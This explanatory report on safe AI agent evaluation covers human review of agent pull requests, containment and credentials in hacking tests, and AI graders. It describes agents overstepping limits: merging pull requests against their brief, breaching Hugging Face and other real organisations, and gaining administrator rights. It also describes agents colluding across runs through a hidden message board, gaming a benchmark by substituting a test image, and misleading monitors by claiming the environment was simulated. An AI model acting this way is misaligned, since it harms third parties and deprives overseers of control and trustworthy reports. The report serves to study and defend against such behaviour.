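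Written instructions did not make up for an account with too many permissions. In August, an agent merged two pull requests although its brief told it to do research and take no action. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but a technical mechanism fully enforced only three. Branch protection also covered only main and the production branch. On 14 October, an agent merged seven pull requests into unprotected working branches in 58 seconds, and six no longer had an approval for the version it merged. The combined change still went through the full checks before it reached main.

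A GitHub approval also can't be made conditional. One engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone first fixed a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both changes without the fix. Manji concludes that a reviewer with a condition should request changes instead.

Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts, listing only people as code owners, and letting only people change the protection settings. A person's decision should enter the record through a channel no agent can use. Bashi AI had not yet made these changes three days after the study period, so the remedy is untested there. A study of one startup by its own lead can't show how common the problem is. But any team whose agents share a person's login could have it without knowing, because its records would look like those of a working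 two-person rule.

### How people review agents' changes in practice

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). It has fuller records for 33,596 of them, from the more popular repositories. According to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), the data end on 1 August 2025, so they describe agents that are now more than a year old. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that AIDev recognises agents by their accounts, labels and commit data. This method can miss many agent pull requests. At Bashi AI, about two-thirds of those that Manji attributed to agents carried no marker.

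Agents often edit existing tests. Of the 4,882 agent pull requests in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), 1,983 added tests and 1,500 (31%) modified existing ones. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that, within the same repositories, human pull requests were more likely than agent-supported ones to change or delete tests, and less likely to add them. Most of these edits are probably legitimate, since a test has to change when the intended behaviour does. An edited test is therefore weak evidence of cheating, though these counts don't measure how often agents weaken tests to get their work accepted.

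Changes by agents get somewhat less human review than changes by people. In repositories that receive both, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found at least one human reviewer on 42% of the reviewed agent pull requests and 47% of the reviewed human ones; the rest had only automated reviewers. In open-source AI repositories, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a human review on about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was a median of 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible feedback or reviewer edits in 79% of 364 merged agent pull requests, but someone may have read and accepted those changes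 without leaving a record of the review.

The account that opens a pull request may matter more than who wrote the code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that submitters had merged 78% of the merged agent pull requests themselves, compared with 58% of the human ones. By contrast, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that 61% of human pull requests without third-party approval were merged, usually by their authors, but only 12% of agent ones were. Nearly all the agent changes in its five repositories came from Devin, which works under a bot account. In one project, the same deletion was merged under a human author and stalled under a bot account. The two studies' findings are compatible if many agents in the first worked through their operators' accounts, since an operator can often merge without asking anyone. Giving an agent its own account therefore seems to subject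 it to more outside review than many human authors get.

*Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found agents recorded as approvers in only 54 cases, or 0.24% of merged pull requests, and in 33 of those a person had already reviewed the change. But such records show who carried out a merge, not who decided on it, so the agent-submitted approvals at Bashi AI would have counted as human.

Each change also gets less review as output grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that decided in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, active developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, based on the 564 developers with at least three active months. That figure includes the effects of other changes across the company, and the more cautious estimate of the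 gain from using AI is 1.46 times.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge, though they needed no extra rounds of review. (*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a larger analysis in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds.) The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the reversal rate wouldn't reveal a security hole that nobody had found yet. They also consider the productivity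 gain an upper bound, because the company was unusually committed to AI and didn't limit spending on it.

### Whether human review can keep pace

If reviewers struggled when output doubled, it may be unrealistic to require people to approve every change. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by its deputy security chief, Clinton, gives "about 80%". Both figures come from Anthropic itself. Clinton adds that an internal agent merges more than half of the code, while human engineers own final approval. According to Manji, Anthropic merges more than 30,000 changes a day. Spending five minutes on each would take 2,500 hours a day, the full working day of more than 300 people.

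Compulsory review may not have been worth much. The web company Vercel used to require human approval for every change to its largest repository. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that people approved over half of those changes without a comment.

One option is to reserve human review for the riskiest changes. An agent now reviews and merges 58% of the pull requests in Vercel's repository without a human reviewer, and the average time to merge has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes leaving style, bugs and tests to Claude, while people review changes that need specialist knowledge. Leaving the tests to the model that writes most of the code suits security work poorly, because the tests are supposed to check that model.

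Review by risk also depends on who rates the risk. An agent that could label its own change low-risk could decide whether anyone read it. Rating risk by file location avoids this but misses dangerous changes in files not marked as high-risk. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can be merged without human review and tracking which code people no longer read.

Another option is to keep strict human approval for changes to tests and permissions and relax it elsewhere. That could still be a lot of work, because 55% of the pull requests in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* added or modified a test. Exempting new test files would be risky, because Wang and colleagues made every SWE-bench result a pass with one nine-line file. A narrower rule covering security tests, workflows, permissions and the files that control test runs is probably manageable. The evaluator's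 own check runs automatically, so it can cover every change without taking up reviewers' time.

Staged release helps with faults that reviewers miss. The developer tries a new version in a test environment or with a few customers, and rolls back to the old one if something breaks. GitHub can require a successful deployment to a test environment before a merge. Manji reports that Anthropic now runs its automated tests after merging but before deployment. In that arrangement, the evaluator's check should block deployment instead of the merge.

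Rollback works for faults that show up quickly and do no lasting harm. It can't retrieve a confidential file that the email assistant has already sent. Developers are also unlikely to roll back a weakened security test, because the product keeps working and its checks keep passing.

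## Keeping production credentials and live systems out of the test

Merge rules protect a repository, but an agent with a working key can copy a company's database or delete its records without opening a pull request. An evaluator therefore has to control which keys an agent can obtain during a test and which machines it can reach. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AISI each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people or systems outside the test. Google confirmed a similar case in September.

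### Tests that run without the usual safeguards

A released model usually comes with monitoring, instructions to stay within bounds, and classifiers that block dangerous requests. Capability tests leave out some of these safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model could do for someone who got past them. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its products' classifiers, and AISI and Anthropic also ran hacking tests with classifiers switched off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that testing this way is safe only if the environment keeps the agent contained.

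After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often agents compromise systems outside their task. With the instructions and software of Codex, its coding product, the rate was less than 1% of the rate under a plainer research setup. These experiments were preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself, but the large gap gives a rough measure of how much protection a test loses in the plainer setup, which the test environment has to make up for.

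Hacking tests are also hard to monitor because the agent's assigned attacks set off ordinary security alarms. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that runs such tests for AI developers, reports that existing tools flag most of these attacks.

### Keys that open little and expire soon

Most tests can use mock services and dummy keys. If a test needs a real service, the evaluator can limit the credential in three ways. A *short-lived* credential expires after minutes or hours. A *per-run* credential is used for one run, and the evaluator revokes it afterward. A *least-privilege* credential permits only the operations the task needs.

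Suppose the email assistant has to send messages through a real mail server because the mock can't reproduce the server's spam filter. The evaluator creates a key for run 17 that expires after two hours and can only send from one test account to addresses in one test domain. Anyone who steals the key can send mail to those addresses until it expires, and the evaluator can trace the key to run 17 in the server's log. A permanent key shared by all runs could expose every mailbox on the server, and the evaluator couldn't tell from the log which run had leaked it.

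It is safer still if the agent never sees the key. A *broker* is a separate program that holds the key and makes calls for the agent:

1. The agent asks the broker to send a message. The request contains no key.
2. The broker checks the request against the rules for this run, such as the permitted sender, recipients and number of messages.
3. If the request is allowed, the broker adds the key and calls the mail server.
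4. It removes anything secret from the server's reply and passes the rest to the agent.
5. It records the request under the run's number, in a log that the agent can't edit.

The agent has no key to copy into a file, post online or pass to another agent. SplitBench's relay is an intermediary of this kind that forwards requests only to the model's host.

A broker with loose rules lets the agent misuse a key it never holds, and a broker that fetches any web address is effectively an internet connection. The agent can also attack the broker, so the broker should run on a separate machine, hold keys for only one run and be unable to issue new ones. A short-lived key must be renewed several times during a long run, and the runs behind Anthropic's incidents each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. A control program outside the agent's reach should handle the renewals, because an agent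 that can renew its own key can keep its access indefinitely.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI ran ExploitGym in containers with no direct connection to the internet. Some tasks needed software packages, so the agents could use an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial service that stores packages and fetches them from outside. OpenAI chose this arrangement partly to keep the containers off public networks, but Artifactory became the agents' main way out.

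Many runs also shared one Artifactory credential, so agents in separate runs could write to the same place. By mid-May they were leaving notes for one another there, and the notes grew into a message board where agents exchanged techniques and stolen credentials. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to give the shared credential administrator privileges.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* show how often staff had a chance to intervene.

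| Date in 2026 | What staff had noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The warning did not lead to a wider response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
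| 5–6 July | Artifactory had crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They rebuilt it, removed the shared credential and blocked the known weak points |
| 7 July | They had no sign of further trouble | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 19 July | A new alert pointed to unusual activity by Artifactory accounts | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
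| 20 July | Hugging Face recognised credentials that OpenAI had found among the agents' files | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely |

The 27 June decision is the most troubling, because the responders knew that agents were communicating through a service meant for packages and using it to move through the network. OpenAI does not explain why this did not justify stopping. The agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers two weeks later, on 11 July.

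The repair in early July also shows that a better credential achieves little if the service behind it is weak. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, OpenAI believed it had solved the problem. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had rebuilt the message board by writing their notes as folder names. They later exploited a different flaw in Artifactory to send requests anywhere. On 9 July, the rebuilt service issued year-long access tokens to users who had not logged in.

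Once online, the agents found keys that OpenAI had no power to restrict. One agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, checked that they allowed changes to files, and posted them on the message board. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, taken full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. Strict limits on the keys an evaluator issues therefore don't help much if the agent can reach the internet and find keys that other people have left exposed.

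The agents also opened a draft pull request in a private Hugging Face repository. Nobody merged it, but it triggered an automated workflow that sent a signal to an outside machine. GitHub makes a person approve workflow runs for its own coding agent because of this risk.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, three days before the 19 July alert at OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's own data was affected. While responders were investigating the alert, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the sensors of its monitoring tool. That same day, agents in another run found material for a signing key, which is used to create new credentials, that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used it to make themselves administrators again. After a breach, the evaluator therefore has to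 end the run, replace every key the agents could have seen, and clear out whatever they left behind.

METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI control, separately reviewed the agents' behaviour.

### Unsolved tasks and a substituted test image

The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, mostly to its hardest tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal attempts. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700.

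Some of the 198 tasks may be impossible, as ExploitGym had warned, while others may just be very hard. Time could explain part of the pattern, because agents that used more reasoning were also more likely to join the message board. An evaluator can't remove every unsolved task, because a test of maximum capability needs tasks that current models can't do. But it can confirm that each task has a solution within the rules and let the agent give up. GPT-5 cheated far less on ImpossibleBench's bug-repair tasks when it could hand them back. Anthropic later found a case where a model broke into other organisations' systems after being unable to abort its task.

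One group of agents tried to change the fixtures instead. ExploitGym loads its target machines from stored images, and from 9 July, the agents got Artifactory to store their own image under a trusted image's name. Any target started from that image would have run the agents' code and given them the solution. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any run had loaded or executed the false image.

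The evaluator could have guarded against this by requesting each image by its hash. The hash of the agents' image would not have matched, whatever name Artifactory stored it under. The list of hashes has to come from somewhere the agents can't write to.

### The UK institute's open connection

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would, which meant they had no network barrier to get past. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

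In the worst case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused it. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them. As with OpenAI's message board, separate runs could affect one another, but these messages were on a public website, where evaluators cannot control what stays online.

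The actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up traffic through an anonymity network. Within an hour, AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. It found no resulting harm but concedes that in several cases this depended on alert people rather than any technical barrier.

AISI names several contributing causes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the rules. Agents in other runs behaved the same way even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed their training made this unnecessary. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough. It will now require a reason each time it grants internet access.

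### Four developers and one outside evaluator

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. These six runs took place in environments built by Irregular. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In one test, Irregular's fictional target company had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application.

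Other developers had also used Irregular. CTV News quotes Meta's statement that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service after Irregular inadvertently gave the model internet access. The Record reports that OpenAI acknowledged a similar incident, separate from the Hugging Face breach, in which its model compromised a website that shared the fictional target's name.

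Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) describes three runs of an Irregular test in May in which Gemini entered real companies' systems, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials found in public repositories. Google said that Gemini stopped each time after working out that the company was real. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* adds that Google discovered the incidents in July. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a generous reading, since Gemini stopped only after it had got in and Google took about two months to notice.

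| Evaluator | Internet access | How the evaluator or developer found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got out through a permitted service | Its own alert, eight days after agents first ran code at Hugging Face |
| AISI | Open on purpose | Its own alert, three days after the first action |
| Irregular, testing Anthropic's models | Open by mistake | Anthropic's review of old transcripts, months after the earliest case |
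| Irregular, testing Google's model | Open by mistake | Google's discovery, about two months later |

An outside evaluator can judge a model more impartially than its developer can, but the evaluator's network is not necessarily closed. Using one may also add risks. Four developers relied on Irregular, so its mistakes affected all of them, and Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood what the other had set up. Siddik's review recommends listing every outbound path and testing each one before the run. Trying to reach a public website from inside Irregular's environment would have taken a few minutes. That check would not have exposed the flaws in Artifactory, so a capable agent also needs live monitoring.

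Irregular argues that the disclosures all concern a single issue in one evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three incidents. The Record quotes a critic, Woodward, who objects that a shared cause does not make several break-ins one incident.

Irregular also says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. However, it runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, 5,000 independent runs would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one incident.

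### What Anthropic found later

In August, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed some transcripts, and it found a fourth incident when it scanned them. The incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in an environment built by the same outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its hacking tests, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

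In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. When researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real, it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Telling an agent that everything around it is simulated is therefore dangerous if that might be wrong, because the agent can cite the statement as a reason to continue.

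Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had resumed external cyber testing after a pause of several weeks. Outside evaluators must now meet set requirements before running Anthropic's unreleased models without the cyber safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company was also moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

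### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it

The team running a test usually wants to finish it. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to deliver its results, and a developer may be waiting for them before a release. Stopping can waste a day's work, while most of the harm from continuing falls on outsiders who don't know the test exists.

OpenAI has announced changes to both the environment and the decision to stop:

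- High-risk runs may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached web service that some tasks need.
- Code from these runs has to execute inside virtual machines, with separate network controls around the machine and around the wider cluster.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can reach, and it has removed Artifactory from the research environment.
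- AI monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions, with the goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour.
- Staff who receive a page can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- A new protocol will set out who may pause a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

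The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue a run. On 27 June, staff had traced the alert to real activity, so under this rule they should have paused the run if the system had rated the alert as severe. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

Two of the changes have weaknesses. The cached web service is another permitted internal service, and in May agents used an earlier version of it to reach the internet and set up their own relay on Hugging Face. An agent's reasoning can also mislead monitors that read it. When Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that relied on the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour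 reliably.

Several people should each have the authority to stop a run on their own, and at least one of them should have no stake in the result. That person needs access to the logs and a working stop button, because the test team could refuse a request to stop. Independence isn't enough by itself. The incident responders who let the run continue on 27 June probably had less at stake than the researchers who wanted the score.

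They also needed criteria written before the run. In a hacking test, an alert about hostile activity is useless as a criterion because every run would set it off. The criteria should instead be boundary violations: contact with an address that isn't on the approved list, use of a credential that wasn't issued for the run, or communication between runs that should be separate. By 27 June, the agents had already communicated between runs that should have been separate.

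Some of these stops will turn out to be unnecessary. In an invented example, if a stop delays testing by one day and a breach would set it back by the equivalent of 100 days, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach exceeds 1%, even without counting harm to outsiders. Staff can often lose less time by freezing the virtual machines, so that the run can continue from the same point if the alarm was false.

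Restarting a test should require more checks than stopping one. Someone outside the test team who did not make the repair should approve the restart, after another person has tried to escape the repaired environment. OpenAI resumed its tests the day after it finished its repairs in July, and agents were back online within about a day. AISI and Anthropic stopped much faster than OpenAI had in June, but they acted after OpenAI's public disclosure, when people across the field were looking for such incidents.

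### How much realism a closed test loses

Irregular argues that a test without internet access can understate what a model could do for real attackers, who use the internet. It does not estimate by how much. Most of Anthropic's hacking tests have no internet access, and ExploitGym was not supposed to have any either.

How much a test loses by excluding live systems probably depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A vulnerable program has the same flaw inside a sealed virtual machine as on a company's server, so a test of whether an agent can exploit it should lose little. The evaluator can supply fixed copies of any tools and manuals the agent needs. A test of how well an agent researches a company or finds leaked passwords loses much more, because a mock internet contains only what its builders thought to include.

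An evaluator could measure how much realism is lost without internet access by giving one model the same tasks under two conditions, with a fixed library of tools and with closely monitored internet access, and comparing the number of legitimate successes. With 200 tasks in each condition and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 percentage points, so the comparison could detect a large loss of realism but not a small one.

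Further evidence links realism to an agent's willingness to attack. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems. Smaller details also matter. Karamchandani and colleagues found that new tool names alone changed attack success by more than ten points.

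A more realistic test is also more dangerous if its boundary fails. Hacking exercises often contain lifelike companies and websites, so an agent can't tell from a target's realism that it has left the exercise. Irregular plans to check before each run whether its fictional names match real ones. A simpler precaution is to use web addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. But an agent might recognise such an address as part of a test, so an evaluator who needs convincing names has more reason to keep the network closed.

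Dummy credentials sacrifice less realism. A well-made one looks like a real key until the agent tries it, and the mock service can accept it as a real service would accept a real key. If the evaluator also sets an alarm on any attempt to use the credential outside the mock service, it becomes a tripwire. OpenAI plans to add decoys of this general kind.

For the few questions that require live websites, the evaluator can let the agent read approved sites through a broker that blocks uploads, logins and new accounts. An agent can still send messages with read-only access, as OpenAI found when agents in training hid messages to one another in web addresses. Someone should therefore watch the run as it happens and be able to stop it.

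## Using AI models as graders and reviewers

OpenAI and Anthropic now use AI monitors to watch risky tests because people can't read everything the agents do. In an evaluation, an AI model can grade an answer, for example by deciding whether the email assistant's reply dealt with the late delivery. It can also read transcripts to look for cheating, and review proposed changes to code or fixtures before someone merges them.

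An AI grader should be as independent of the tested system as a human grader would be. It should be a different model from a different developer, and it also needs its own prompt and its own source of information.

| Job | Model and developer | Prompt | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading an answer | Unrelated to the tested system | The evaluator writes the criteria before the run | Expected answers and records that the agent can't alter |
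| Reading a transcript | Unrelated to the agent that produced it | Names the breaches to look for | Network and tool logs as well as the agent's own account |
| Reviewing a change | Unrelated to the model that wrote it | Asks for faults and leaves out the author's arguments | The original specification and a protected copy of the tests |

The last column is easy to neglect. A claim about a simulated environment misled some of Anthropic's own monitors, and it could have misled another company's monitor too.

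### When two reviewers miss the same fault

Suppose two reviewers each miss a fault with probability *p*. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability *p*². If the misses have correlation *r*, the probability is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

The second term is the covariance of the two misses. A miss with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and *r* is the fraction of that variance the two reviewers share. With *p* = 0.1, 1% of faults get past both reviewers at *r* = 0 and 5.5% at *r* = 0.5. At *r* = 1, 10% get past both, so the second reviewer catches nothing that the first misses.

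If two reviewers each miss a fault with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *r*, the second reviewer will miss a fault that the first has missed with probability *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). When *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, that probability is 55%. Out of 1,000 faults, 55 would then get past both reviewers, compared with the ten an evaluator would expect if they assumed the misses were independent.

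### How much models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. These percentages can't be used as *r* in the formula, because they don't show how often two models fail on the same question.

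Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured *r* directly with recent models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs for which they had trusted labels. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Two models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The formula gives a similar result for an error rate of 8%, with both models wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

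The three models did worse on 300 pairs from a dataset about safety, with an average accuracy of 71% and a correlation of 0.60 between their errors. By the formula, any two would both be wrong on about 21% of those pairs. The models were judging chat answers, so the correlation could be higher or lower for faults in a security test.

Choosing a judge from another company made little difference. Among the most capable models, the correlation averaged 0.42 between those from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. Adjusting for how hard each question was left the correlation almost unchanged on the first dataset and lowered it only from 0.42 to 0.38 on the second. However, Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty with much weaker models, so the adjustment may miss questions that only strong models find confusing.

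The errors of strong models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, which makes a weak model useful as a second judge. With that correlation, a judge that is wrong on 8% of pairs and one that is wrong on 34% would both be wrong on about 3.6%. Two of the strong judges would both be wrong on 4.8%. But the mismatched judges would disagree on about 35% of pairs, compared with 6% for the strong ones, and someone would have to settle each disagreement.

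Even a judge built on a different principle may repeat other judges' mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the errors Jev was most confident about, ordinary language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Some of these may not be real errors, because the judges often gave lower marks than the human raters, who may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out.

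Adding more judges therefore adds less evidence than the number of votes suggests. By a standard formula, *n* judges with average correlation *r* are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by running five small models with two styles of prompt each. With an average correlation of 0.21, those ten are worth about 3.5 independent judges. The three strong models, with a correlation of 0.56, are worth about 1.4. The researchers also compared a significance test that treated every vote as separate evidence with one that counted each pair of answers once. In up to 28% of comparisons, only the first found a significant difference.

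### Preference for familiar answers

Shared errors also favour some systems over others. A judge with no answer key will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, and reject a right answer that differs from its own. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. An evaluator who uses an older, weaker model to grade a new one may therefore underestimate the new model's capabilities.

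*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity by how much more often two models agreed than their accuracy would predict. All nine judges gave higher scores to more similar models, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the answering model's accuracy. One Qwen model scored a smaller Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

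Models can favor their own output even when the grading criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether code would pass 5,685 tests whose real outcomes were known. For tests that the code had failed, they compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own code with how often it wrongly passed code by unrelated models. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, but it was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code by unrelated models. The ratio was about 1.7 to 1.8 for the two Claude models, and two of the 12 judges were no more likely to wrongly pass their own code.

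Some of that may reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than favouritism. A strong model mostly fails on hard problems, where any judge is likely to go wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge still votes for the replacement, self-preference can't be the reason. The paper concludes that a judge's uncertainty creates part of the bias that earlier studies reported. Pombal and colleagues found that the bias persisted when they controlled for difficulty, but the ratio of 20 isn't adjusted for it.

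A model that overlooked a bug while writing code may overlook it again when judging the code, even if it has no preference for its own work. For an evaluator, the missed faults matter more than their cause, but the cause affects the remedy. Hiding the names would help if judges favoured their own answers because they knew whose they were. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that showing judges the names changed the bias by only about 8%, reducing it slightly.

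*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges also favoured other models from their own family, so leaving a judge's own answers out of the comparison isn't enough to remove the bias. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. On a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 rated itself about four points higher than a panel did, and the largest distortion from any judge was about ten points. Differences of this size could easily change the order of two leading models.

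### The joint test by Singapore and South Korea

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea compared an AI grader's judgments with people's in a realistic agent test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes 12 office tasks that could lead agents to reveal confidential information, such as sending outsiders a meeting summary when the notes also discussed suing them. Each institute built its own test environment and ran three agents ten times on each task. A fourth model graded the runs against 5 to 15 yes/no criteria per task. The institutes made these criteria as factual as they could, preferring "No API keys were disclosed in any email" to "No sensitive information was disclosed".

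People then checked about 10% of the runs. They agreed with the AI grader on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. The grader had access to the agents' actions as well as their messages, so it could catch false claims. In one run, the agent wrote that it had attached a staff handbook to an email, and the grader failed the agent because the record of the email showed no attachment.

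Most disagreements were over how to interpret a criterion. In one case, the agent had to summarise a list of software issues and leave out sensitive data, but it read only the titles. The grader counted this as safe handling. The human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent had never opened the text containing the secrets. In a security evaluation, the grader's interpretation could result in a pass for a protection that was never tested.

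The high agreement rates are also weaker evidence of reliable grading than they seem, because the agents met most of the criteria. The AI grader marked about 88% of criteria as met in Singapore's runs and 85% in Korea's, so a grader that always answered "met" would have agreed with people nearly that often. For example, if 100 of 1,000 criteria were real breaches, a grader that missed 30 of them and made no other mistakes would still agree with people 97% of the time.

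Baek and colleagues graded the agents with a different model from the ones being tested, but they also used the grader's model to play the user in every conversation. In one run, this simulated user invented a flight reservation and the agent carried on as if it were real. They used separate prompts for the two roles and report no sign that sharing a model affected the grades. Using a third model would still have been safer, since a model that invents a plausible fact may also accept it when grading.

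### Three roles for one model in SplitBench

In the SplitBench study, Claude Opus 5.5 converted the tasks, reviewed the conversions and then attacked them. Houlamy and colleagues separated the roles by prompt. They told the reviewing agent, which had not written the conversion, to find what was wrong with it and to assume that the code to be graded was hostile. The reviewer raised problems with 173 of the 180 conversions before approving them, and in 67 it raised at least one security problem. A model can therefore find many faults in work by another copy of itself.

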